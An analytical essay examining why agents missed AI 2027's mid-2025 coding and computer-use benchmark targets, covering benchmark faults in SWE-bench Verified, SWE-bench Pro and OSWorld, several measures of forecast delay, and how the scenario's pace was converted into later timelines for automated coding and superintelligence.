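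Memorisation could also have helped the models that finally passed 85%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an automated reviewer that estimated the probability that the model had memorised each patch. The reviewer gave weight to copied code and comments but discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Mythos Preview kept its lead over earlier models however strict Anthropic made the cutoff for excluding a problem. This is better evidence that the model improved on earlier ones than that its exact score of 93.9% is accurate.

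### Tests that accept wrong answers

Another fault inflates scores even for a model that has memorised nothing. The hidden tests check for only some of the ways a repair can fail, so a wrong patch sometimes passes. *SWE-ABS*, by Yu, Cao and colleagues, applied stricter tests to 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that the original tests had accepted, and rejected 19.78% of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

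That loss of 16.6 points is about as large as the share of problems OpenAI found faulty, 16.4%. Some of the stricter tests may also reject good repairs, so the true loss could be smaller. But correcting Opus 4.1's score for faulty tests would mean lowering it for lax tests as well as raising it for unfairly strict ones.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers, who came from three projects that supply 95 of the 500 problems, would have rejected many of the patches. Maintainers can reject a patch for poor style or organisation as well as for bugs, so their verdicts don't directly give a corrected score.

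### SWE-bench Pro as a replacement

A better test might have settled how capable the models were. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. In its check of that test, OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model had reproduced a complete repair word for word.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731. AI agents then ran tests and read the code for the flagged problems, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem and found 249 broken.

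Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that accept only one implementation and descriptions that omit requirements. The Decoder describes a problem from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two. Other problems had misleading descriptions, or tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers found weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the agents found in their review.

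The best score on SWE-bench Pro still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. High scores on broken problems therefore occur outside SWE-bench Verified too, and weak tests can produce them even without memorised answers.

These faults make SWE-bench Pro a weaker check on the older test. Mythos Preview's 24-point lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro is too large to dismiss, but differences of a few points between models may mean little. OpenAI did not recommend a replacement and called for new tests written by experienced developers.

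### How much of the coding miss the faults explain

By limiting the highest score a model could reach, the faults explain at most 1.4 points of the 10.5-point miss, and later scores suggest that the true figure is lower. Tests that reject correct repairs probably lowered Opus 4.1's score by several more points, but lax tests and memorised answers probably raised it by at least as much. The estimates come from different models and overlap in unknown ways, so adding them up would be falsely precise, but they give no reason to think that the models' real ability was closer to 85% than their scores were.

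The forecast was also for a score on this particular test, faults included. The problems had not changed since August 2024, and every plausible starting score came from the same set. A forecaster who extended the trend toward 85% should have allowed for some bad problems limiting scores near the top, so almost all of the coding miss still counts as a forecasting error.

### Faults in OSWorld

Agents could score well above 65% on OSWorld despite its faults. In Epoch AI's review of the repaired test, one reviewer examined every task and another checked a sample. They found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36 of 361. An agent that failed all of these could still score 90%, and the best systems had reached about that level by August 2026.

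Some checks are too strict. One task asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the script also requires pickup and return at noon, which isn't in the instruction. In another task, the stored answer to a calculation is 24.93, while Epoch's reviewers got 25.27. Other checks are too lax. In one task, a user whose spreadsheet is magnified to 260% asks the agent to zoom out a little, and the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

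Roughly another tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, so their difficulty can change without anyone editing the test. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend on the travel site TripAdvisor. The task's script reads information from exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. Scores from different months can therefore differ even if the agents are equally good.

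Ambiguous instructions are harder to count. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, center and left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group. One of Epoch's reviewers thought the task hopelessly unclear. The other guessed the intended meaning correctly. Because people had scored 72% on the original test, Epoch reasoned that ambiguity could affect at most 28% of the tasks. Agents have since scored far above 72%, so they must be able to guess what most of the unclear instructions mean.

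An agent can also do well without much skill at using a screen, because code can replace much of the clicking. Epoch found that agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher than those without. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes downloaded a software package for editing spreadsheets even when its scaffold included no such tools. The scores therefore overstate how well agents handled menus and buttons, as CoAct-1's ten-point drop without its programming model suggests. This doesn't invalidate them, because using code is a legitimate way to complete the "basic computer tasks" in the footnote.

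Faults in the tests can explain much more of the computer-use miss than of the coding miss. On the original OSWorld, the best agents fell roughly 12 points short of the forecast. The repairs in OSWorld-Verified seem to have closed about eight of those points, leaving a gap of 4.2.

The remaining gap is 15 tasks, fewer than half of the roughly 36 with serious errors. If strict or broken checks wrongly failed CoAct-1 on 15 tasks, it would have met the target on a sound test. Nobody has checked its runs for this, and lax checks may have passed it on some tasks it didn't complete correctly. Agents missed the published target, but the test isn't accurate enough to show that they lacked the ability *AI 2027* had forecast.

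## The size of the miss in points, months and pace

By 31 August 2025, agents were 10.5 points short of the coding target and 4.2 points short of the computer-use target. Estimates of how far behind schedule that put them vary, often because people measured different things. Working from much the same scores, people have described the forecasts as a few weeks off, a third too fast and too fast by a factor of two.

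### Four measures

The simplest measure is the gap in percentage points:

*gap = target score − best score at the deadline*

For coding with one attempt, the miss is 85 − 74.5 = 10.5 points. Calculating it requires no starting score or later results, so anyone could have done so on 1 September 2025. But a miss measured in points depends heavily on the exact day. On 31 July, the best single-attempt score on the repaired version of OSWorld was 56.0%, nine points short of the target. Four days later, the CoAct-1 system from Song and colleagues cut the gap to 4.2 points.

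The gap in points also stays the same after the deadline, no matter how soon agents reach the target. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), a LessWrong post tracking 53 of the scenario's predictions, gave 74.5% against 85% as the clearest example of a capability running late. The post discusses Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities but not its score of 93.9%, which had already passed the target.

The share of the predicted gain compares the rise that happened with the rise in the forecast:

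*share = (best score at the deadline − starting score) ÷ (target score − starting score)*

Measured from the public leaderboard's 65%, coding scores rose 9.5 of the forecast 20 points, or 48% of the forecast rise. This measure accounts for the size of the forecast rise, since a ten-point gap is a much larger error when the forecast rise is 12 points than when it is 50. Its weakness is that it depends on the starting score, which is used to calculate both the actual and the forecast rise.

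It also treats every point as equally hard to gain, although the problems still unsolved at high scores tend to be the difficult ones. To go from 65% to 85%, agents had to cut the number of unsolved problems from 175 to 75. By the deadline they had cut it to about 128, a fall of 27%. A second fall of 27% would have left 93 problems and a third would have left 68, so agents needed about 2.7 such cuts to reach the target. By that count, they were 37% of the way there.

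This isn't because 85% was close to the highest possible score. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking based on the company's own tests, listed Claude Opus 5 first, with 97% in a simple scaffold.

The delay is what most people mean when they call a forecast late:

*delay = date agents reached the target − deadline*

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 85% on 16 April 2026, 228 days or 7.5 months after the deadline. Nobody can calculate a delay until a model reaches the target, and a single release can change it by months. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which includes a model from as late as 20 May, lists only Opus 4.7 above 81%. By September, Vals AI listed models from DeepSeek and OpenAI above 96%. Based on these two lists, the delay would have been between nine and 12 months if Anthropic had released nothing in April.

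The date could also have been earlier, since Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally six weeks before it published the model's scores. When a reader of wingspan's July post asked how "lumpy" progress on these tests was, Aaron Staley pointed to the steady climb of the Claude Sonnet models, but the climb was much less steady after that.

The pace ratio puts the delay in proportion to the length of the forecast:

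*pace ratio = days the forecast allowed ÷ days agents took*

Counting from the publication of *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, agents took 378 days to reach the coding score forecast for day 150, so they moved at 40% of the forecast pace. In a five-year forecast, the same 7.5-month delay would lower the pace only to 89%. The AI Futures Project uses a similar multiplier in its own grading, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

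A single model release can shift the pace ratio, just as it can shift the delay. The ratio also doesn't account for the age of the starting scores, which were weeks or months old when the scenario came out. The coding ratio would rise to about 0.45 if it were measured from the end of February 2025, the month Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

If scores rose at a constant rate, the share of the predicted gain and the pace ratio would be equal. For example, if scores made half the predicted gain by the deadline, the full gain would take twice the predicted time, so both numbers would be one half. When the two numbers differ, progress must have changed speed after the deadline or come in a jump.

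### The results

All rows use the 31 August 2025 deadline. The row for the original OSWorld uses Staley's figure of 55.6%, the likely best score in October, as an upper limit for August.

| Test and kind of score | Start | Best at deadline | Gap in points | Share of predicted gain | Target reached | Delay in months | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | 65% | 74.5% | 10.5 | 48% | 16 April 2026 | 7.5 | 0.40 |
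| SWE-bench Verified, parallel attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 4.8 | 67% | By 16 April 2026 | 7.5 or less | 0.40 or more |
| SWE-bench Verified, the authors' figures | 72% | 74.5% | 10.5 | 19% | 16 April 2026 | 7.5 | 0.40 |
| OSWorld-Verified, one attempt | 35.8% | 60.8% | 4.2 | 86% | 24 November 2025 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| OSWorld-Verified, several attempts allowed | 35.8% | 60.8% | 4.2 | 86% | 3 October 2025 | 1.1 | 0.82 |
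| Original OSWorld | 38% | 55.6% or less | 9.4 or more | 65% or less | None known | – | – |

Agents were late on both tests by every measure, and much later on coding. With one attempt, they took about 1.6 times as long as forecast to reach the computer-use target, compared with 2.5 times for coding.

An earlier deadline makes both the pace ratio and the delays look worse. If "mid-2025" meant 30 June, the forecast covered only 88 days. The single-attempt pace ratio would fall to 0.23 for coding and 0.37 for computer use, and the delays would grow to 9.5 and 4.8 months. Because the forecast period was so short, reading the vague "mid-2025" as two months earlier nearly halves the ratio.

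For computer use, the ratio of 0.64 is a better figure than 0.82, which is somewhat flattering because it depends on Agent S3's ten attempts at each task. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), the paper on that system, reports that choosing among the attempts added 7.3 points with GPT-5 and 10.4 points with the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Either gain is larger than the gap at the deadline. No comparable ten-attempt score seems to exist for an agent of April 2025, so the 0.82 compares a final score that used extra attempts with a starting score that did not.

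Even the 0.64 ratio depends on Claude Opus 4.5 having passed the target by 1.3 points, which is less than the spread between repeated runs of some systems. If only bare models in the official record are counted, the target was passed on 8 March 2026 and the ratio falls to 0.44, about the same as for coding.

The 86% share for computer use has a different problem, which is that its starting score comes from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its final score from a team of models working together. The best model working alone at the deadline scored 47.3%, achieving 39% of the predicted gain. At a constant rate, single models would have reached 65% in mid-April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 reached it in November 2025, so the 39% share made single models look much further behind than they turned out to be.

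Mixing the two versions of OSWorld happens to make little difference to the share of the forecast gain that models achieved. Starting from Operator's 38% on the original test and ending with 60.8% on the repaired one gives 84%, close to the 86% for the repaired test alone. The choice of version affects the gap between forecast and score far more, since that gap more than doubles on the original test.

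By the same measure, agents beat the forecasts in the survey about AI in 2025. According to Epoch AI's figures, the gain in the best OSWorld score by the end of the year was 135% of the gain respondents had predicted, or 118% if Opus 4.5's single-attempt 66.3% is used as the final score.

### Why the starting score decides the coding result

The authors' figures for coding give a share of 19%, the lowest in the table, although the target and the final score are the same as in the single-attempt row. The difference comes entirely from starting at 72% instead of 65%, which takes seven points off both the actual and predicted gains. The actual gain falls from 9.5 points to 2.5, while the predicted gain falls only from 20 to 13.

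Other reasonable choices of scores put progress at about half the predicted pace. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single-attempt score of 62.3% gives 54% of that pace. Using leaderboard scores for both the start and the end, 65.4% in April and about 75.2% in the summer, gives 50%.

These shares can be checked against what happened next. Each one implies a date for reaching 85%, assuming that scores kept rising at the same average rate:

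- From the authors' 72%, agents would have reached the target on 23 May 2027.
- From the leaderboard's 65%, they would have reached it in the middle of February 2026.
- With parallel attempts, from 70.3%, they would have reached it in the middle of November 2025.

The actual date was 16 April 2026, so the 65% start was off by two months and the authors' start by 13. The parallel-attempt figure is harder to judge because Anthropic published no such score for Opus 4.5. If that model could have reached 85% with parallel attempts when it came out on 24 November, the pace ratio would be 0.64, the same as for computer use.

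The 19% also depended heavily on the date. According to an author's comment under the AI Futures Project's grading, the cut-off for the exercise was exactly the end of 2025. By then Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9%, which would be 68% of the predicted gain from the same 72% start. The AI Futures Project could not yet calculate a pace ratio from a date, because no model had a published score of 85%. Its conclusion that progress on the test was "surprisingly slow" was fair, but the 19% exaggerates how slow it was.

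### Why commentators disagreed

Three people gave a verdict on the timing in 2025, and each was right about something.

On 18 July, wingspan guessed that the two targets might take twice as long to reach as forecast, about six months instead of three. The guess rested on scores that came from the same source at the start and end of each comparison. Coding rose from 65% to 75% on the leaderboard, and computer use rose from 38.1% to 45.2% on the original OSWorld. Agents had therefore made half of the predicted gain in coding and about a quarter of it in computer use. "Twice as long" follows from the coding scores, but the OSWorld scores imply closer to four times as long.

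But wingspan judged the forecasts as if their time was up, when only 106 of the 150 days had passed, assuming a deadline of 31 August. At the rates of progress wingspan had observed, coding would have taken 1.4 times as long as forecast and computer use 2.7 times. In the end, coding took 2.5 times as long and computer use 1.6 times. The order reversed partly because coding progress stalled over the summer and partly because later OSWorld scores came from the repaired test.

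The average of those two multiples is about two, so wingspan's guess held up well as a rough multiple, though less well as a date. Six months after publication was 3 October 2025, the day of Agent S3's result, but a single-attempt result took seven weeks longer and the coding result more than six months longer. Eli Lifland replied in July that waiting until the end of August "probably won't change the directional update", which proved correct.

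*Checking in on AI-2027* was much more favorable in October, saying the predictions were late "by weeks, not months". It cited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified and about 62% on OSWorld-Verified by 29 September. The post counted both scores as "one month late" and three points short. It later added Agent S3.

For computer use, the post's verdict of a one-month delay is right if ten attempts count, since that score reached the target on 3 October, 33 days after the deadline. With one attempt, the delay was 12 weeks, which most people would call months. For coding, the verdict was wrong because Sonnet 4.5 was still three points short of the target. The post treated that gap as a small matter separate from the delay, but the best parallel-attempt score had risen by only 1.8 points in the four months since May. At that rate, three more points would take nearly seven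 months.

The post also mixed scores that aren't comparable. It used parallel attempts for coding but a single attempt for Sonnet 4.5's computer use, and it compared scores on the repaired version of OSWorld with a target for the original. For coding, measuring from the leaderboard's 65% to the post's 82% would mean that agents had made 85% of the predicted gain by the end of September. The share is 80% if both scores use parallel attempts (70.3% to 82%) and 61% if both use single attempts (65% to 77.2%).

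Staley's reply was more careful, comparing parallel attempts with parallel attempts. He found a rise of about 12 points in six months, against a forecast of about 15 in five. That is two points a month instead of three, or 33% slower, and he called it a lower bound.

The post's author answered that the scenario was only about 25% behind, because agents had nearly hit the targets in five months instead of four. That 25% is an increase in time, equal to a 20% cut in speed, while Staley's 33% is a cut in speed, which makes progress take 1.5 times as long. The author also undercounted the months. The period from 3 April to 29 September is 179 days, compared with the 150 allowed, so the increase was 19%, and agents had still only nearly reached the targets.

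In the same exchange, Staley extended the slow rise since May and estimated that parallel-attempt scores would take almost seven more months to pass 85%, making progress over 60% slower than forecast. Counted from Sonnet 4.5's release, that would be about 20 April 2026. Opus 4.7 passed 85% on 16 April, and the pace ratio of 0.40 means progress was 60% slower than forecast.

Staley was somewhat lucky. Staley had extrapolated from scores that used parallel attempts, but the published score that passed 85% came from a single attempt, after a winter in which the best scores hardly moved. The jump to 93.9% was also far from a steady rise of 0.45 points a month. Still, of the three verdicts, only Staley's gave roughly the right date for coding.

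His first estimate for computer use was less accurate. Based on the 55.6% score on the original OSWorld, he estimated that progress was about 46% slower than forecast, but he soon withdrew that claim. On the repaired test, the single-attempt score showed that progress was 36% slower. Another commenter had expected models to reach both target scores in October or November. They reached the computer-use target in that period, whether one attempt or several were allowed, but reached the coding target about five months later than the commenter expected.

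By mid-2026 the argument had narrowed. One reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* thought the scenario's capability forecasts looked broadly on time. In reply, someone who appears to be *AI 2027 Tracker*'s author agreed that agents had passed 65% on OSWorld, "just late", but put the coding target 10 to 12 months behind. That estimate is too long for any sensible deadline. The delay was nine and a half months even when counted from 30 June 2025, and a 12-month delay would require a deadline in April 2025, the month the scenario came out.

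## What the misses say about the scenario's later dates

*AI 2027* is named for the year in which its fictional company automates AI research and builds a superintelligence. Most readers care about the 2025 scores mainly as early evidence for or against that date. A score below the forecast in August 2025 is evidence about 2027 only if it reflects how fast AI is advancing in general. The shortfall could also come from unusually optimistic forecasters or the quirks of a single test.

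### A survey that also overestimated coding

The survey about AI in 2025 helps separate these explanations, because its respondents forecast the same two tests without having to fit their forecasts into a scenario. The AI Digest ran the survey around the end of 2024 and recruited 421 people, mostly through its AI newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% of them said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction above 10%.

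That outlook is close to the one behind *AI 2027*, and two of the scenario's authors took part in the survey. If the survey and the scenario share an error, people outside the scenario's team made it too, but people with a very different view of AI might still have avoided it.

| Test | Score when forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Best score at end of 2025 | Share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
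| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, include results from OpenAI's o3. The AI Digest updated its reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents reasoned from the older coding score of 55%. Even measured from that lower score, models made only 78% of the predicted gain in coding.

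Respondents overestimated the score on only one of the five tests, coding. Their forecasts were nearly exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too low for hacking and computer use.

The survey's forecasts were for the end of 2025, four months after the scenario's. Linear interpolation between the survey's starting scores at the beginning of the year and those forecasts gives about 83% on SWE-bench Verified and 48% on OSWorld at the end of August. *AI 2027* forecast 85% and 65% for that date, and the best scores were 74.5% and 60.8%. The two coding forecasts were almost the same, and both were at least eight points too high. The scenario's computer-use forecast was much more accurate than the survey's, partly because it was based on newer information. Operator's score of 38% in January 2025 was already more than a third of the way from the survey's starting score to its year-end forecast.

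Some respondents who explained their coding forecasts thought that fixing bugs suited the new reasoning models, or that companies would work hard on a test they featured in their announcements. Others expected scores, already at 72%, to climb quickly toward 90%, as they had on other tests. Epoch AI broadly agreed with these arguments and thought forecasters as a group could learn little from having guessed too high. Many respondents had wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores on Cybench for fear of scrutiny.

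Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well in the survey as those who expected them later, who had a slight but not statistically significant lead. Since a year of results didn't clearly separate the two groups, five months of scores on two tests can hardly distinguish a takeoff in 2027 from one in 2029.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 65%

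The AI Futures Project nevertheless considers the early results a useful guide to the later dates. The method behind its February 2026 grading is to write a detailed scenario, wait, measure how fast events are following it, and shift the remaining dates to match. The project calculated a pace multiplier for each numerical prediction about 2025 and combined them into one figure, roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

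Company valuations show how such a multiplier works. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and had reached $500 billion by October, about six months later, which is less than half the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion.

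The combined figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly kept pace with the scenario. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project combined the predictions within each category, then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%.

A made-up case shows why the two methods differ. If seven predictions about computing power were exactly on pace and eight others, in four categories, were at half pace, the plain average would be 73%. The average of the five category averages would be 60%, because computing power would count for a fifth of the total instead of nearly half.

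Averaging by category makes sense if computing power matters less than what AI can do with it. The AI Futures Project says that most of its uncertainty about timelines is about how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and it can track capability directly. Still, another reasonable way of averaging gives a figure nearly 20 points higher than the 65%.

METR's time horizons raise a similar problem, because they show coding ability improving either on schedule or about a third too slowly, depending on which forecast they are compared with. An 80% time horizon is the length of coding task that a model has an 80% chance of completing. The longest one was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the project's April 2025 forecasting model, chosen from the paths in which AI overtakes the best programmers in March 2027. But the graph that the project originally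 shared showed a different path because of an error, and the longest horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of that path.

Time horizons also suggest that the slow progress on SWE-bench Verified in summer 2025 was peculiar to that test. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. By this measure, progress in coding sped up in 2025, though the post found no very large jumps.

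Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, was also behind the scenario's forecast. AI 2027 had started from too high an estimate. It came out before METR released its trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. The authors then lowered their estimate for early 2025 so far that their new estimate for the end of the year roughly matched the old one for its beginning. In a comment under the grading, a member of the AI Futures Project pointed out that uplift had grown significantly during 2025, so the grade was "arguably" too harsh.

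### From a pace to a date

To convert a pace into a date, the AI Futures Project stretches the time between publication and a predicted event:

*new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) ÷ pace*

The calculation uses 2025.25 as the publication date and the start of 2027, 1.75 years later, as the date when coding is fully automated. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 1.75 years become 2.7, which moves full automation to December 2027. Superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The takeoff, the period between these two events, therefore lasts about 18 months instead of 12.

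The project then adjusted the dates again because it expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow down. It first set the AI Futures Model, its simulation of AI progress, so that the takeoff fell on the dates above with no slowdown. Adding the slowdown moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the help AI might give in designing better hardware, and that help would make the dates earlier.

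The next table applies the first formula, without the slowdown adjustment, to several of the paces that someone could take from the scenario's results.

| Source of the pace | Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 85%, one attempt | 0.40 | August 2029 | February 2032 |
| OSWorld-Verified, 65%, one attempt | 0.64 | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| Authors' grading, averaged by category | 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
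| Authors' grading, median of 15 predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| Cybench, 85% | 1.27 | August 2026 | May 2027 |

The dates for automated coding span three years. The earliest has passed, and in that month the scenario's authors still expected automated coding to be at least a year away. The OSWorld result probably matches their 65% figure by coincidence, since that figure combines measures as different as company valuations and computing power.

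### Weak points in the extrapolation

The two forecasts each cover only five months, a very short baseline for predicting an event 21 months after publication. If "mid-2025" means 30 June instead of 31 August, the coding pace falls to 0.23, and the formula's date for the full automation of coding moves to late 2032, three years later than in the table.

There is also no good reason to expect the ratio of actual to forecast pace to stay constant. If agents stayed 7.5 months behind the scenario, as they were on the coding target, coding automation would arrive in August 2027, two years earlier than a constant pace of 0.40 implies. Computer use fits neither a constant ratio nor a constant lag, because agents reached 65% on OSWorld at 0.64 of the forecast pace and 80% at 1.03. By contrast, one reader of the AI Futures Project's grading had predicted that reality would lag further behind the scenario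 every year as AI matured like other technologies.

The scenario assumes that progress accelerates in 2027, when its AI systems start to speed up AI research. A slow start would delay that feedback but wouldn't show how strong it will be once it begins. Its strength depends on how much AI helps researchers, which SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld don't measure.

The survey about AI in 2025 shows how far benchmark scores can diverge from economic results. Its respondents forecast the scores fairly well, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI cites a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue seems to contradict the second half, since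 it grew faster than almost anyone expected.

Measurements of usefulness inside AI companies are much less reliable. A later METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speedup of about four times. These estimates differ widely on the quantity most relevant to a takeoff, and the staff survey may well be biased upward.

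The best reply to these objections is that the authors never relied on the extrapolation alone. In August 2026, Kokotajlo compared it with three other forecasting methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and was struck that all of them gave similar dates. He then moved his forecast for automated coding one month earlier to account for the scenario's pace, a change small enough that the argument for it doesn't need to be very strong.

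The same few people chose the inputs for each method, so the agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it would be if different people had chosen them. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it might have favored inputs that confirmed its views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing.

### The authors' forecasts up to August 2026

The authors' timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened in 2026. The authors now mostly forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that codes so well that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave it a 50% chance of arriving.

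| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress on long coding tasks. After seeing results for new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from five and a half months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. With a doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. The update also counts progress at 65% of the scenario's pace as evidence, since at that pace an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028.

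Other forecasters were revising in the same direction, including Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the survey about AI in 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) predicted in January that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released only weeks later, was already about 12 hours. Cotra warned against taking that number literally, because METR's test had become almost too easy for the best models and the estimate's margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

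*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added methods based on uplift and revenue. The uplift method assumes that the speedup AI gives programmers, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies worked at twice their normal speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

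In the same update, the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and estimated that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of its pace. Coding automation would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. But the project excluded the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power because it considered them old, so the new estimate leaves out the scenario's clearest miss.

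Removing the two targets is defensible for measuring the current pace, since models had passed both by then and a late result from 2025 would otherwise lower the average permanently. It is harder to defend for judging the accuracy of AI 2027's forecasts. In either case, the increase from 65% to between 70% and 90% reflects both faster progress and a change in what was counted.

Other choices pushed the figure down. The authors' grading included the scenario's largest error, its forecast of how many people would name AI as an important issue. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author conceded that this measure probably didn't belong in the grading, because public attention doesn't change how fast AI advances. Leaving it out would have produced earlier dates.

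Lifland's median remained more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, although both had seen the same grades. Both men relied on judgments that benchmark scores could not settle. Lifland made his forecast later than the model's because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. He had also distrusted the model behind *AI 2027*, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder when he expected 2030.

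### Todd's review of other forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, made the worst forecasts. AI experts did better but also expected too little progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and events they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

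Todd was among the forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025, the month of the scenario's coding miss, he predicted as part of a forecasting panel that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026, although the result had not yet been formally validated.

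Todd counted *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. The scenario had predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd relied on the authors' own figure of 70% to 90% for the scenario's overall pace. His review is good evidence that other forecasters did worse, but it doesn't independently confirm how close the scenario came.

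In February, the AI Futures Project calculated that a typical path at the scenario's speed would bring the 80% time horizon to about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought that forecast was about right. The twentyfold gap looks bad for the scenario. It is more than four doublings, which would take about 17 months at the rate Kokotajlo estimated in April. But METR's test may be too short to measure the newest models properly, as Cotra's warning suggests, so the real gap could be much smaller.

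### The November 2026 update

The latest forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), is much closer to the original scenario. The update responds to a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The update converts this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

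Kokotajlo and his coauthors on the update now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather use only AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the group, put his 50% date for a Superhuman AI Researcher at around the end of 2028.

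The authors checked the new forecast in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the speedups that staff report gives mid-2028. None of these calculations directly uses a score from SWE-bench Verified or OSWorld.

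When the authors kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date was February 2027. But less than three months earlier, the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%. Because the model forecast the speedup so poorly, that median deserves less weight, and so do February's adjusted takeoff dates of mid-2028 to mid-2030, which came from an earlier version of the same model.

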